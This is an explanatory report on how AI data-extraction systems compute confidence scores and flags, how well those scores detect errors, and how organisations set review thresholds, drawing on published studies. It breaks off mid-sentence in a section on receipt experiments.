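# Confidence scores and flagged uncertainty in AI-assisted data extraction, and how people verify the output

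## Data extraction, its errors and the person who checks it

Data extraction means finding specific information in a document and recording it in a fixed structure, such as the columns of a spreadsheet. An accounts clerk does it when copying an invoice total into a payment system. So does a hospital researcher who goes through patient records to count complications, or a scientist who gathers the results of fifty clinical trials to combine them. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and people spend less time typing values and more time checking values that software has filled in. Many of these systems attach a number or a warning mark to each value to show how far the person should trust it.

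### From the page to the database

A buyer's payment software needs five items from a stationery supplier's scanned invoice: the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the tax and the total. Each item is a *field*, and the list of fields, with the format each value must have, is the *schema*. In Microsoft's commercial *Document Intelligence invoice model*, each entry in the schema has a name (such as CustomerName), a data type, a description and a standardised form for the output.

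The scan is only a picture to a computer. In the older arrangement, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the picture into text, and a second program then looks for the values in that text. The second program is now often a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. It receives the text and the schema and returns a value for each field. Many current models can also read the picture directly. *OCR or Not?* (2026), a comparison of extraction methods, tested models with the image alone, the OCR text alone, and both.

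Whether a model receives OCR text or the page image can greatly affect its accuracy. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on scanned forms from a Texas health system, many of them handwritten. The forms included cognitive tests and questionnaires about attention disorders in children. When the OCR program Tesseract read the page first, the model GPT-5.4-mini extracted 27.8% of the scores correctly from the cognitive tests and 67.1% from the questionnaires. Given the image instead, the same model reached 81.4% and 97.5%. Handwriting is hard for traditional OCR, so the gap would probably be smaller on a cleanly printed invoice. Errors also arise because a form shows which number belongs to which label by placing them side by side, and a plain stream of text loses that arrangement. *From Pixels to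 Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from noisy documents, found values attached to the wrong labels for this reason.

A clinical trial report goes through the same steps. The schema might ask for the number of patients in each group, their average blood pressure after treatment and the method used to assign them to groups. But the report has no box labelled "sample size". The numbers of patients recruited, randomised and analysed may all differ, and they may appear in the abstract, in a table and in the middle of a paragraph on page four, so the extractor has to choose which number to record.

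In both cases, a person called the *reviewer* then compares the extracted values with the document and corrects any errors. Checking values that someone or something else has extracted is called *verification*.

### How a value goes wrong

The simplest error is a misread character. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 6,133 documents and includes an example in which a model returned a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32. Faint print, crossed-out digits and rotated scans make such misreadings more likely. Hsu and colleagues attributed 90 of GPT-5.4-mini's 260 errors on the cognitive tests to misread numbers.

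A value can also be correct but entered in the wrong field. In another example from Ji and colleagues, the model read a document's net total correctly but entered it as the gross amount.

A *fabricated value* is one that the document does not contain. The same benchmark includes one, an address that appears nowhere on the page. On the attention questionnaires, GPT-5.4-mini sometimes supplied ratings for rows that the respondent had left blank, which accounted for 86 of its 497 errors there.

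An *omission* is the reverse, a value that is in the document but missing from the extracted data. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave 58 clinical trial reports to three models, Gemini-2.0-flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini. Omissions made up 87.8% of errors, and incorrect values 10.3%. Gemini-2.0-flash found 76.0% of the statistical results with a prompt written for the medical topic, up from 44.5% with a generic one.

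How much an omission matters depends on whether anyone notices it. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study of invoice extraction, Kumar (2026) argues that a wrong value with no sign of error is more dangerous than a visibly missing one. This is reasonable for invoices, which all have a total, so an empty box stands out. It is less clearly true of trial reports, where many fields are legitimately empty because the researchers never measured the item. A mistaken blank therefore looks like a valid answer, and a reviewer who checks only the extracted values will not see the ones the model left out.

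The hardest error to see is a value that was read correctly but answers the wrong question. One schema in the trial study had a field for the percentage of men in the treatment group, which was 5%. The extracted value was 10%, the percentage for the whole trial. A reviewer who searches the report for "10%" will find it, and will notice the error only if they remember that the field covers the treatment group alone. Sometimes the schema is at fault. UiPath, which sells automation software, tells its customers to give every field a single consistent meaning, on the grounds that a field that can confuse a person will also confuse the model.

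Ji and colleagues used a program to check whether each extracted value appeared somewhere in the text of its document. Models with similar results on that check still differed widely in accuracy. Looking up a value on the page exposes fabrications and many misreadings, but it doesn't catch a number in the wrong field or an answer to the wrong question.

These errors are not rare. The same benchmark counted any mismatched character as an error, and on documents with predefined schemas the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 82.4 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.6. Kumar found that GPT-4o got about 26% of the fields wrong in a sample of 1,339 invoice fields.

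### Scores, flags and thresholds

With error rates like these, somebody has to check the output, but checking every value takes up much of the time the software saved. Systems therefore assign a *confidence score*, a number, usually from 0 to 1, meant to show how likely an extracted value is to be correct. They compute it in several ways, some of which work much better than others. According to Microsoft's documentation, a score of 0.95 is intended to mean that the value is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20.

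A *threshold* is the score a value needs to be accepted without a human check. If an organisation sets it at 0.9, the software accepts every value that scores 0.9 or more and sends the rest to a reviewer. A *flag* marks a field that the reviewer needs to check. The software can flag a field because its score is below the threshold or for another reason. Hsu and colleagues, for example, had two models read every page and sent a page to a person whenever the models disagreed about anything on it.

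Reviewers overlook things as well. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong values that a reviewer looks at and leaves uncorrected. If only flagged fields get a check, and the reviewer does not spoil any value that was right, then

wrong values that remain = wrong values without a flag + (miss rate × wrong values with a flag).

Suppose that software extracts 1,000 fields, gets 60 wrong, and flags 200 for review, including 45 of the wrong ones. The reviewer corrects 36 of those 45 and overlooks 9, a miss rate of 20%. Nobody checks the other 15 wrong values because the software did not flag them, so the final dataset contains 24 errors. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system in which people check only the flagged fields. Better flagging reduces the 15 unflagged errors, and more careful review reduces the 9 overlooked ones. The two may also interact, since a flag can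 change how closely a person looks.

Organisations check extracted data in three main ways. A reviewer can check every field against the document, or check only the flagged fields and accept the others unseen. In the third method, *independent double extraction*, two extractors work through the document without seeing each other's values, and someone then resolves the differences.

### How often people get it wrong

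A machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with the human error rate. The broadest source is *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covers 93 papers that reported how many errors a clinical database contained and how the data got into it.

| Method | What happens | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Range across studies |
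|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | A person finds the values in a patient's record | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 0.70–27.84% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads a completed paper form | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 0.02–3.58% |
| Single entry | One person types in a completed form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 0.04–6.50% |
| Double entry | Two people type in the same form separately, and a third resolves the differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 0.04–0.33% |

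The papers date from 1978 to 2008, and most reported an error rate in passing, without comparing methods. Studies also count errors differently, which can change a rate by a factor of two or more. But differences in counting can't fully explain the gap between the first row and the third, which shows that people who abstracted records made errors more than twenty times as often as people who typed in forms.

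A typist copies values from a form that someone has already filled in, so the errors are slips of the eye or the finger. If the study treats the form as correct, a typist who accurately copies a wrong number has made no error. An abstractor has to find the values in the medical record. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, define the task as a search through the record that involves some direct matching but commonly also categorising, coding, interpreting, summarising or calculating. They compiled a list of causes of error from 155 articles and then put the main items to experienced abstractors. Records contradict themselves, and doctors leave out normal results. When a note contains the phrase "possible infarction", the abstractor must decide whether to enter a possible heart attack as a heart attack, and two careful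 people can decide differently.

Training and supervision lower the error rate. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, followed a study of newborns at 30 American sites where every abstractor took a course and a second abstractor regularly repeated a sample of the work. In 215 repeated cases they found 573 errors, which is 3.04% of the fields that contained a value, or about 1.2% of all fields, since empty fields are easy to get right. The rate fell by about half a percentage point with each further round of checks. The second abstractor disagreed with the first 2,394 times, so only about a quarter of the disagreements were the first person's error, and mistakes that both people made in the same way went undetected. The researchers also point out that automatic checks for impossible values miss wrong values that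 look plausible, which a person has to find by going back to the record.

People appear to make more errors when extracting data from research articles. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol of a randomised trial, cites an estimated error rate of about 30% when one person extracts the data, regardless of experience. The estimate counts even small discrepancies as errors, so it does not mean that 30% of the values were badly wrong.

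*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with gpt-oss:20b, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, on extracting data from 49 ultrasound reports into a schema of 185 fields. The assistant got 98.40% of the fields right and the model got 86.02%. Much larger models exist, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to what AI can do. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report, and most errors came from breaking data-entry rules, for instance by reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but failing to split them across three fields. The model was also more accurate when copying, scoring 97.3% on dates and 92.7% on numbers but only 77.3% on fields that required it to choose a category, where it had to handle negations and match the doctor's wording to a fixed list of terms.

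All these figures describe people who extract data themselves. A reviewer of AI output instead looks at a finished value and decides whether to change it, and there have long been reasons to doubt that people do this well. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets using single entry, double entry or entry with a visual check. The visual check was not significantly better than no check, and it left about thirty times as many errors as double entry. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields.

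Those students had no indication of where the errors were. A confidence score or flag is supposed to provide one, so that people can focus their limited attention on the fields that most need it. When an extraction system marks the values most likely to be wrong, do fewer wrong values reach the final dataset?

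## How a confidence score is computed

A confidence score is useful to a reviewer only if it tends to be lower for wrong values than for right ones, and that depends on how the score is computed. Some systems derive it from the probabilities that a language model computes as it generates text, others prompt the model to rate its confidence, and others measure how legible the page was. These methods detect different errors, and even together they miss some.

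A single invoice field shows how the methods differ. The methods are real, but the invoice and its scores are invented. Suppose the stationery supplier's invoice ends with five lines: subtotal 400.00, tax 80.00, total 480.00, deposit paid 100.00 and balance due 380.00. The payment software needs the balance due, but a crease in the paper makes the 8 in 380.00 look like a 3. The extraction model might therefore return 330.00. Or it might return 480.00, which is printed clearly two lines higher but is the total before the deposit is subtracted.

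### Scores from the model's output

A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Before each token it computes a probability for every candidate and then picks one, usually the most probable. The standard confidence score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the n tokens that make up the value:

mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

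The mean log-probability is zero or below, and its exponential is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the model writes 330.00 as three tokens, "330", "." and "00", with probabilities of 0.80, 0.99 and 0.99. The mean log-probability is −0.081 and the score is 0.92. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, but averaging raises the score because the other two tokens would be nearly certain whatever the amount. A clearly printed 480.00 might get probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, for a score of 0.98.

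These probabilities measure how predictable the text was, not how likely it is to be correct. Kumar points out that if an OCR program garbles a number and the language model copies the garbled version faithfully, the wrong value gets a high probability. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) notes that a correct value can also score low, because a model can often express the same answer in several ways and may split its probability between "380.00", "380" and "$380.00". Many developers can't use the method at all, because the company that runs the model doesn't expose the probabilities. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro exposed them when Goh and Mueller ran their tests.

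A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Kumar had GPT-4o rate each extraction with a whole number from 0 to 100 and described in the prompt what each range of numbers meant. The model generates this rating as text rather than calculating it with a formula. A model that read the creased 8 as a 3 is likely to misread it again when it rates its own answer, and may well write 95. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, an article on Microsoft's extraction software, warns that language models are notoriously overconfident about their own answers.

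Asking for a separate check works better than asking for a rating. The program sends the document, the schema and the finished values to a language model in a second call and asks it to find mistakes. CONSTRUCT, a method by Goh and Mueller of the software company Cleanlab, makes five such calls at once. Some ask for a rating of the whole output and some for a rating of every field. Others ask for a list of the fields that look wrong, and the program then gives each listed field 0.1 and every other field 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its ratings.

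CONSTRUCT also scores whole documents, and a document counts as wrong if any of its fields is wrong. In one of Goh and Mueller's datasets, where the task was to extract personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the documents were free of errors. One bad field barely lowers an ordinary average, so part of the document score uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. If nine fields score 0.99 and one scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.90 and the harmonic mean is 0.52. Goh and Mueller tested the method on the output of five models over four datasets of text and tables. It detected wrong fields and wrong documents better than simpler checks by the same verifier model, GPT-4.1-mini. The mean log-probability worked well for some extraction models and badly for others.

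A check of this kind may catch the 480.00 because it compares the page with the field's description. Extend, which sells extraction software, designed its checker partly for this purpose. Byatnal (2026), in *Introducing Review Agent*, explains that the checker looks for other values in the document that could plausibly fit the field, and scores each extraction from 1 to 5, with reasons. One of Byatnal's examples is a field named only "amount" on a document with a subtotal, a total and a balance due. The checker can flag the field as ambiguous, but it can't determine which amount the customer wanted. Byatnal gives no figures on how often the checker finds real errors.

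Another approach is to run the extraction several times and see whether the answer changes. Language models have a setting, the *temperature*, that controls how often they pick a token other than the most probable one. With some randomness switched on, the score is

agreement = number of runs that returned the value / total number of runs.

Kumar used five runs. If four of them return 330.00 and one returns 380.00, the misread value scores 0.8, which gives the reviewer some indication of a possible error. But five runs can produce only a few different scores, so many fields tie, and the method costs five times as much as a single extraction. It also doesn't help with the 480.00, because a model that interprets "amount owed" as the invoice total will probably return 480.00 every time and give it a score of 1.

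### Scores from the page

OCR programs give each word they transcribe a confidence score, which is lower where the print is faint, blurred or damaged. On the invoice, the creased figure might get 0.55 and the 480.00 might get 0.99. The 0.55 is a good warning, and it can be useful even when the extraction model reads the image directly instead of the OCR text, since print that is hard for one program to read is often hard for another. The 0.99 is accurate but doesn't help, because the OCR program did read 480.00 correctly.

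Microsoft's Document Intelligence service scores transcription and position separately, according to its documentation, *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*. The word score covers whether the software read the characters correctly. For custom models, the field score covers whether it took the value from the right place. Microsoft advises customers to look at both. More recent versions include the word scores in the field score for custom models, but a customer on an older version who looks only at the field score could accept a misread number because the software had found the right line.

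*Grounding* links an extracted value to the place in the document that supports it. The quality of that link can also contribute to the score. The simplest test is to search the OCR text for the value. If the OCR program correctly read the creased figure as 380.00 but the model extracted 330.00, the search for 330.00 finds nothing and the score should drop. If both misread it as 330.00, the search succeeds, and the search for 480.00 succeeds in either case.

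Searching also raises false alarms, since extraction software often reformats what it finds. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Quantiphi, searched invoices and other business documents for the values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted from them. The search found no match for 7.5% of the fields. In one currency column, it failed for 688 of 1,263 fields.

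The alternative was to give the page and the extracted values to a second, smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which draws a box on the page to show where each value appears. Another program then computes separate scores for the value and the box, because either can be wrong without the other. For example, the software may extract 380.00 correctly but put the box on the line for the deposit. The small model initially put the box in the right place for only 42.1% of fields, but reached 85.2% after training on 10,500 documents.

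Invoices can also be checked without a language model. The subtotal plus the tax should equal the total, the line items should add up, and the due date should not be earlier than the invoice date. Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice system that raises a field's score to near certainty when checks like these succeed. An arithmetic check would expose 330.00, since it fits neither the total nor the balance. But the same rule could push the score for 480.00 close to 1, because 400.00 plus 80.00 equals 480.00. This confirms that 480.00 is the invoice total, but the payment software needed a different amount.

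### Two readings of the same page

If two extractors differ, at least one of them is wrong. Gosmar and Zenezini describe a system that can run several models on the same document, raise a value's score when the models agree and flag the field when they don't. Hsu and colleagues used a similar rule to decide which scanned forms needed human review. Different models are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than five runs of the same model.

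Kumar tried to identify suspect values by giving a single model, GPT-4o, two different tasks and comparing the results. The *Hunter* prompt provides the schema and requires a value for every field, so it tends to produce made-up values for fields that are absent or unclear. The *Mapper* prompt has the model look over the whole document and list the values that stand out. Because it has no set fields to fill, it tends to miss values that are not prominent. A value that the Hunter returns but the Mapper does not list is suspect, even if its token probabilities are high.

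On the stationery invoice, the Hunter might return 480.00 for the amount owed while the Mapper lists 380.00 beside the words "balance due". That disagreement would lower the score of a wrong answer that is clearly printed, which neither OCR confidence nor repeated sampling does. The two readings would not disagree if both rested on the same misunderstanding of the field.

### Ranking values and estimating their accuracy

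A score can be good in two separate ways. The first is *discrimination*, which is how well it ranks right values above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

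*Calibration* is the match between scores and actual accuracy. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the fields into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of values that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (fields in bin / all fields) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

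Zero is a perfect result. A system can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose an extraction model gets eight of ten fields right, and two methods score the results as follows.

| Method | Score of the 8 right values | Score of the 2 wrong values | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | 1.0 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.80 each | 0.80 each | 0.5 | 0 |

Method A ranks the values perfectly, but anyone who took its scores literally would expect almost no errors. All ten scores fall in the top bin, where the average score is 0.982 but only 80% of the values are right. Method B estimates the overall accuracy exactly but doesn't show which fields to check.

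Method A's problem is much easier to fix. *Recalibration* uses fields whose correct values are known to translate old scores into new ones. Isotonic regression, a common technique, replaces each range of scores with the share of values in it that were right. A higher old score never becomes a lower new one, so the fields stay in the same order, apart from new ties, and AUROC barely changes. For method A, recalibration would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0. It can't help method B, which gives every field the same score.

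The old scores don't need to be numbers. Loon Lens 1.0, an AI system that decides which research abstracts belong in a systematic review, rates its confidence in each decision from "Low" to "Very High". In *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening*, Disher, Janoudi and Rada (2024) compared 3,796 of its decisions with those of human reviewers and estimated the chance of an error at each level. It was 65% for "Low", 38% for "Medium", 5% for "High" and 1% for "Very High". Loon Lens screens abstracts rather than extracting data, but an organisation could convert an extraction system's ratings into error probabilities in the same way.

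Good figures on both measures don't guarantee a useful system. On one set of forms, the small model that Harikrishnan and colleagues used placed only 1.9% of its boxes correctly before they trained it. The confidence score for its boxes had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, both close to perfect, because nearly every box was wrong and received a low score. Only about 1% of the fields scored above 0.5.

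### Forty signals in one score

Kumar compared several of these methods on the same fields. The documents were business invoices from DocILE, a public collection, and GPT-4o had extracted about 26% of the sampled fields incorrectly. The combined score begins with the Hunter and Mapper readings and computes 40 features for each field:

- 14 statistics on token probabilities, such as the mean, the minimum and the spread, half of them from each reading
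- 12 on the OCR text, such as whether the value appears in it and how closely nearby words match
- 2 on whether the two readings returned the same value
- 7 on location, such as how sharp the image is there and how far apart on the page the two readings found their values
- 5 that record the type of field, such as a date or a number

Then a program that combines many small decision trees learned from 1,072 fields which patterns went with wrong values. Kumar tested it on the remaining 267 fields.

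| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained on location features | 0.814 | 0.258 |
| Trained on agreement between the two readings | 0.828 | 0.207 |
| Trained on token-probability features | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Trained on OCR features | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Trained on everything except the Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 |
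| Trained on all 40 features | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| All 40 features, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

The three simple methods at the top did poorly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first two accepted every field and the third accepted nearly all. The full score ranked a right value above a wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with about 70% for the mean log-probability.

Kumar attributes the improvement to information from outside the model, arguing that most extraction errors come from the document. The table only partly supports this. OCR features alone had an AUROC of 0.896, against 0.880 for token-probability features alone. That gap is smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 0.02 because the test set had only about 71 wrong values. The Mapper's contribution, from 0.911 to 0.928, is also within the margin of error. A much larger gain, from 0.705 to 0.880, came without any OCR data,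 by replacing one average with a range of statistics from both readings, adding the field type, and training on fields with known answers. Token probabilities evidently contain much information that the usual average discards.

A score can be well calibrated but worse at discrimination than a poorly calibrated one. Before recalibration, agreement across five samples had the best calibration in the ECE column, at 0.075, while the full score had an ECE of 0.199 but ranked the fields far better. Recalibration cut the full score's ECE to 0.034 with almost no loss in ranking quality.

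One of Kumar's headline results can't be right. The paper reports that 99.1% of values were correct among the 80% of fields with the highest scores. But only 73.3% of all values were correct, so even if every correct value were in that 80%, accuracy there would be only about 92%.

The results also come from one extraction model and one author, who works for Perfios, a document-processing company. The most encouraging sign that they hold beyond those 267 invoice fields is a second test on 828 fields from shop receipts, where the score reached an AUROC of 0.858 without any new training. Its calibration did not carry over as well. The ECE was 0.237 until Kumar recalibrated the score on receipts with known answers, which lowered the ECE to 0.025.

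### When the documents change

A score trained on one kind of document can fail on another, and Harikrishnan and colleagues found a much steeper drop than Kumar did. They also used a model's *hidden states*, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes before producing each token. Hidden states are available only if a model's weights are public, so they took them from the small model that draws the boxes rather than from Gemini 3 Flash, which had extracted the values. On 15,291 fields from the kinds of document used in training, the small model's log-probabilities predicted whether the extracted value was correct with an AUROC of 0.730. Adding hidden states and image data from the boxed region raised the AUROC to 0.914. With every feature included and the small model trained for its task, it reached 0.940.

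They then applied that best version to two types of official form absent from its training data. AUROC fell to 0.611 on one, not far above chance, and to 0.783 on the other. ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.193 and 0.354. Gemini 3 Flash, the extraction model, got a larger share of fields right on the new forms than on the old documents, so it did not cause the decline.

The researchers used the box score to investigate what had gone wrong. The hidden states still contained information about which boxes were wrong, but the pattern had changed, so the old model could not find it while a new model trained on the new forms could. About 120 fields with known answers were enough to raise the box score's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on one type of form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. For new documents without known answers, they recommend leaving out the hidden states and relying on log-probabilities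 and OCR checks.

This makes it hard to judge figures that a company reports from its own documents. According to BetaKit's *ApplyBoard researchers say they have a fix for AI's “silent failure” problem*, the education company ApplyBoard built a score from a model's internal numbers to check data from student transcripts. The company said the score could be used to tell correct extractions from incorrect ones with 98% accuracy. Transcripts vary between countries and schools, and accuracy could be much lower on a format that was missing from the training data.

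### What vendors disclose

Commercial products can compute similar-looking confidence scores by quite different methods. Filcik explains that Microsoft trained a separate confidence model for its Content Understanding service to estimate how reliable each field is, rather than having the language model rate its own answer. Filcik also advises customers to calibrate the scores on their own documents, and credits calibration for the results of an insurance company that used the scores to direct its reviewers.

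Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) adds that the score combines several inputs, though it does not list them. In Microsoft's own tests, a new version of the method improved AUROC by about 9% with GPT-4.1 doing the extraction and 14% with GPT-5.2. These figures show the improvement over the old method, but not how well either method ranks values. The score's quality dropped significantly with the smaller models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and Microsoft advises against using them where confidence matters. A customer who moves to a cheaper model may therefore also find it harder to catch that model's errors. Scores are also distributed differently for different types of field, and Microsoft tells customers to recalibrate whenever they change models.

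The software can also make mistakes before it extracts any field, for instance by splitting a batch of scanned pages in the wrong place and treating two invoices as one. Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) announced a preview version that gives separate confidence scores for the splitting and the choice of document type.

The file-storage company Box defines its score much as Microsoft does but does not keep the scores, so customers have to save any they want later. To check calibration, they need to save the scores from the start, because the check compares each value's original score with whether the value turned out to be correct.

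### Errors that escape the scores

Three kinds of error are especially likely to keep a high score or have no score. One is a mistake the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of language models in general rather than document extraction, examined cases where a model gave the same wrong response across repeated samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, and in some cases became more common. The study tested four types of error detection, including some that do not rely on repeated samples, and all four clearly had trouble detecting these errors. Adding a second model helped, which is a reason to compare different models rather than run one model five times.

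Another is a clearly printed value that isn't the one requested, like the 480.00. It is easy to find on the page, and the model is likely to return it consistently with high token probabilities. The 10% figure for men in the trial report was the same kind of error. Harikrishnan and colleagues found evidence that scores are worse in these situations. When a schema had several fields of the same type, such as two dates or two amounts, the AUROC for those fields was 0.050 to 0.133 lower in every test they ran. A second model that checks each value against the field's description can catch some of these errors if the description makes clear which candidate is correct.

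When a system omits a value, there is nothing to score. Omissions were by far the most common error in extracting data from the trial reports that Li, Mathrani and Susnjak studied, so a system that scored only the extracted values would not have warned a reviewer about most of the mistakes.

Some products now score the fields they leave blank. Clairic, an extraction model from the internet company Cloudflare, returns a confidence score and a separate probability that the value is missing from the input. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find a tracking number in an email that did not contain one. The model returned a blank and put the probability that the value was missing at 1. It also returned the amount of tax as a fallback guess, with a confidence of 0.42, so a customer's software has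 to use the right one of the two numbers. The missing-value probability could also expose omissions, since a person should check any blank for which it is low.

Microsoft gives confidence scores to empty table cells too, and computes them partly from how often that cell was empty in the training documents. This works well for a column that is usually blank, but if the column does contain a value and the software misses it, the incorrect blank can still get a high score. If the software skips an entire row, such as the fourth item on an invoice, there is no empty cell to score.

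## How a score decides which fields a person sees

Once every extracted value has a confidence score, an organisation has to choose the threshold above which it accepts values without a human check. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors into the database but takes more of reviewers' time, because they check many fields that were already right. *Coverage* is the share of fields that the software accepts without a human check, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those fields.

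coverage = accepted fields / all extracted fields

selective risk = wrong accepted fields / accepted fields

The table below uses invented figures for 400 extracted fields, of which 60 are wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted fields | Wrong accepted fields | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99 | 1 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 199 | 9 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 299 | 24 | 75% | 8.0% |
| 0 (accept everything) | 400 | 60 | 100% | 15.0% |

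Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 spares reviewers another 100 fields but lets through 8 more errors. Accepting the next 100 fields without review lets through 15 more errors, and accepting the last 101 lets through another 36. Selective risk rises slowly at first because these scores rank right values above wrong ones fairly well. If the scores carried no information, selective risk would be about 15% at every threshold, and a higher threshold would only create more work. Neither number includes omissions.

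### Default cut-offs

Many products come with a threshold already set. Rossum, which sells document-processing software, gives a default of 0.8 in its documentation, *Automation*, and a default of 97.5% in a user guide. Rossum calibrates its scores but warns customers that the threshold is not the accuracy of the fields that pass it. Two customers with the same threshold can have very different error rates. If most accepted values score around 0.98, about 98% of them will be right even with a threshold of 0.8. If most score just above 0.8, nearly a fifth will be wrong.

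A threshold on fields can also leave people with more documents to review than they expect. Under Rossum's score-based setting, one doubtful field sends the whole document to a person. If each of ten fields had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, only about 60% of documents would skip review. But a field with a low score doesn't always need a check, because Rossum's software can also pass a field if the tax and totals add up, or if the same value, such as a bank account number, appeared on at least three earlier documents from the same sender.

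*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype insurance system that extracts items such as injury severity from medical notes and adjusters' reports, with a default confidence threshold of 0.7. Two pharmacists reviewed its output on 20 claims. They agreed with more than 95% of the values that scored above 0.85, but with only about 85% of those that scored between 0.70 and 0.85. A user who kept the default would accept both groups. The percentages are rough because the claims were synthetic and the pharmacists' ratings differed by at least two points out of five in 19% of cases.

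Some scores have no fixed meaning. Hyperscience, another vendor, tells customers in its documentation, *Transcription Accuracy and Automation*, not to interpret its scores as probabilities. In its example, a score of 0.96 corresponds to about 99.74% accuracy. A customer who chose a threshold of 0.99 to get 99% accuracy would send people many fields they didn't need to check.

### Fitting a threshold to labelled documents

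The alternative is to decide how many errors are tolerable, which depends on the field, and work back to the threshold. Suppose a check costs £0.50 and a wrong invoice total costs £25 to put right. Checking then pays whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. For a supplier's phone number, where an error costs £1, it pays only when the chance is above 50%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends weighing losses this way, along with the number of fields that reviewers have time to check. It also recommends separate limits for critical fields such as amounts and account numbers, so that good results on easy fields can't hide bad results on critical ones.

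Finding the threshold that meets a target requires *labelled* fields, for which people have recorded the correct values. Hyperscience's *Transcription Models Overview* describes a commercial version in which the customer chooses a target accuracy, staff check a sample of fields, and the software sets the threshold from the results. The software needs at least 5,000 checked records for text on forms with a fixed layout and 2,000 for text on more variable documents. Until it has them, it uses the threshold the customer entered.

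The way a product counts errors can make an accuracy target easier to meet than it looks. Hyperscience gives the example of 1,000 fields, half of them blank. If the software gets every blank field right and 490 of the 500 others, its overall accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy on fields that contain something is only 98%. Customers can turn on a setting that applies the target to each group separately. Hyperscience also describes a 99.5% target as a limit on errors divided by the total number of fields. If that total includes fields that people review, a system at 50% coverage could get 1% of its accepted fields wrong and still meet the target.

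A common way to choose the threshold is the *add-one rule*. The software tries each possible threshold on the labelled fields and picks the lowest one at which

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ target.

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 199 fields with 9 errors. Adding one to each number gives 10/200, or exactly 5%, which meets a 5% target. With 10 errors the result would be 11/200, or 5.5%, and the software would have to choose a higher threshold. Adding one matters most when few fields are accepted, because otherwise a single correct value at the top of the ranking would count as an error rate of zero. With the adjustment, a 5% target requires at least 19 accepted fields, even if none of them is wrong.

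The rule keeps the average selective risk at or below the target if the labelled fields and the future ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Lonkar advises choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another. The test is no longer independent if someone tries several thresholds on the test documents and keeps the one with the best results.

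### Three failures on shop receipts

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested the add-one rule on the output of claude-sonnet-5, a frontier model, and found that selective risk often exceeded the target. The model extracted 13,859 fields from the OCR text of 800 shop receipts, and 49.0% of them were correct according to automatic labels. Gurram combined several signals into one score for each field, including the model's stated confidence, its agreement across three runs and whether the value appeared in the text.

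Gurram then randomly divided the receipts into two halves, 40 times. In each *split*, he used one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the result. The target was a selective risk of at most 10%. The tests exposed three problems.

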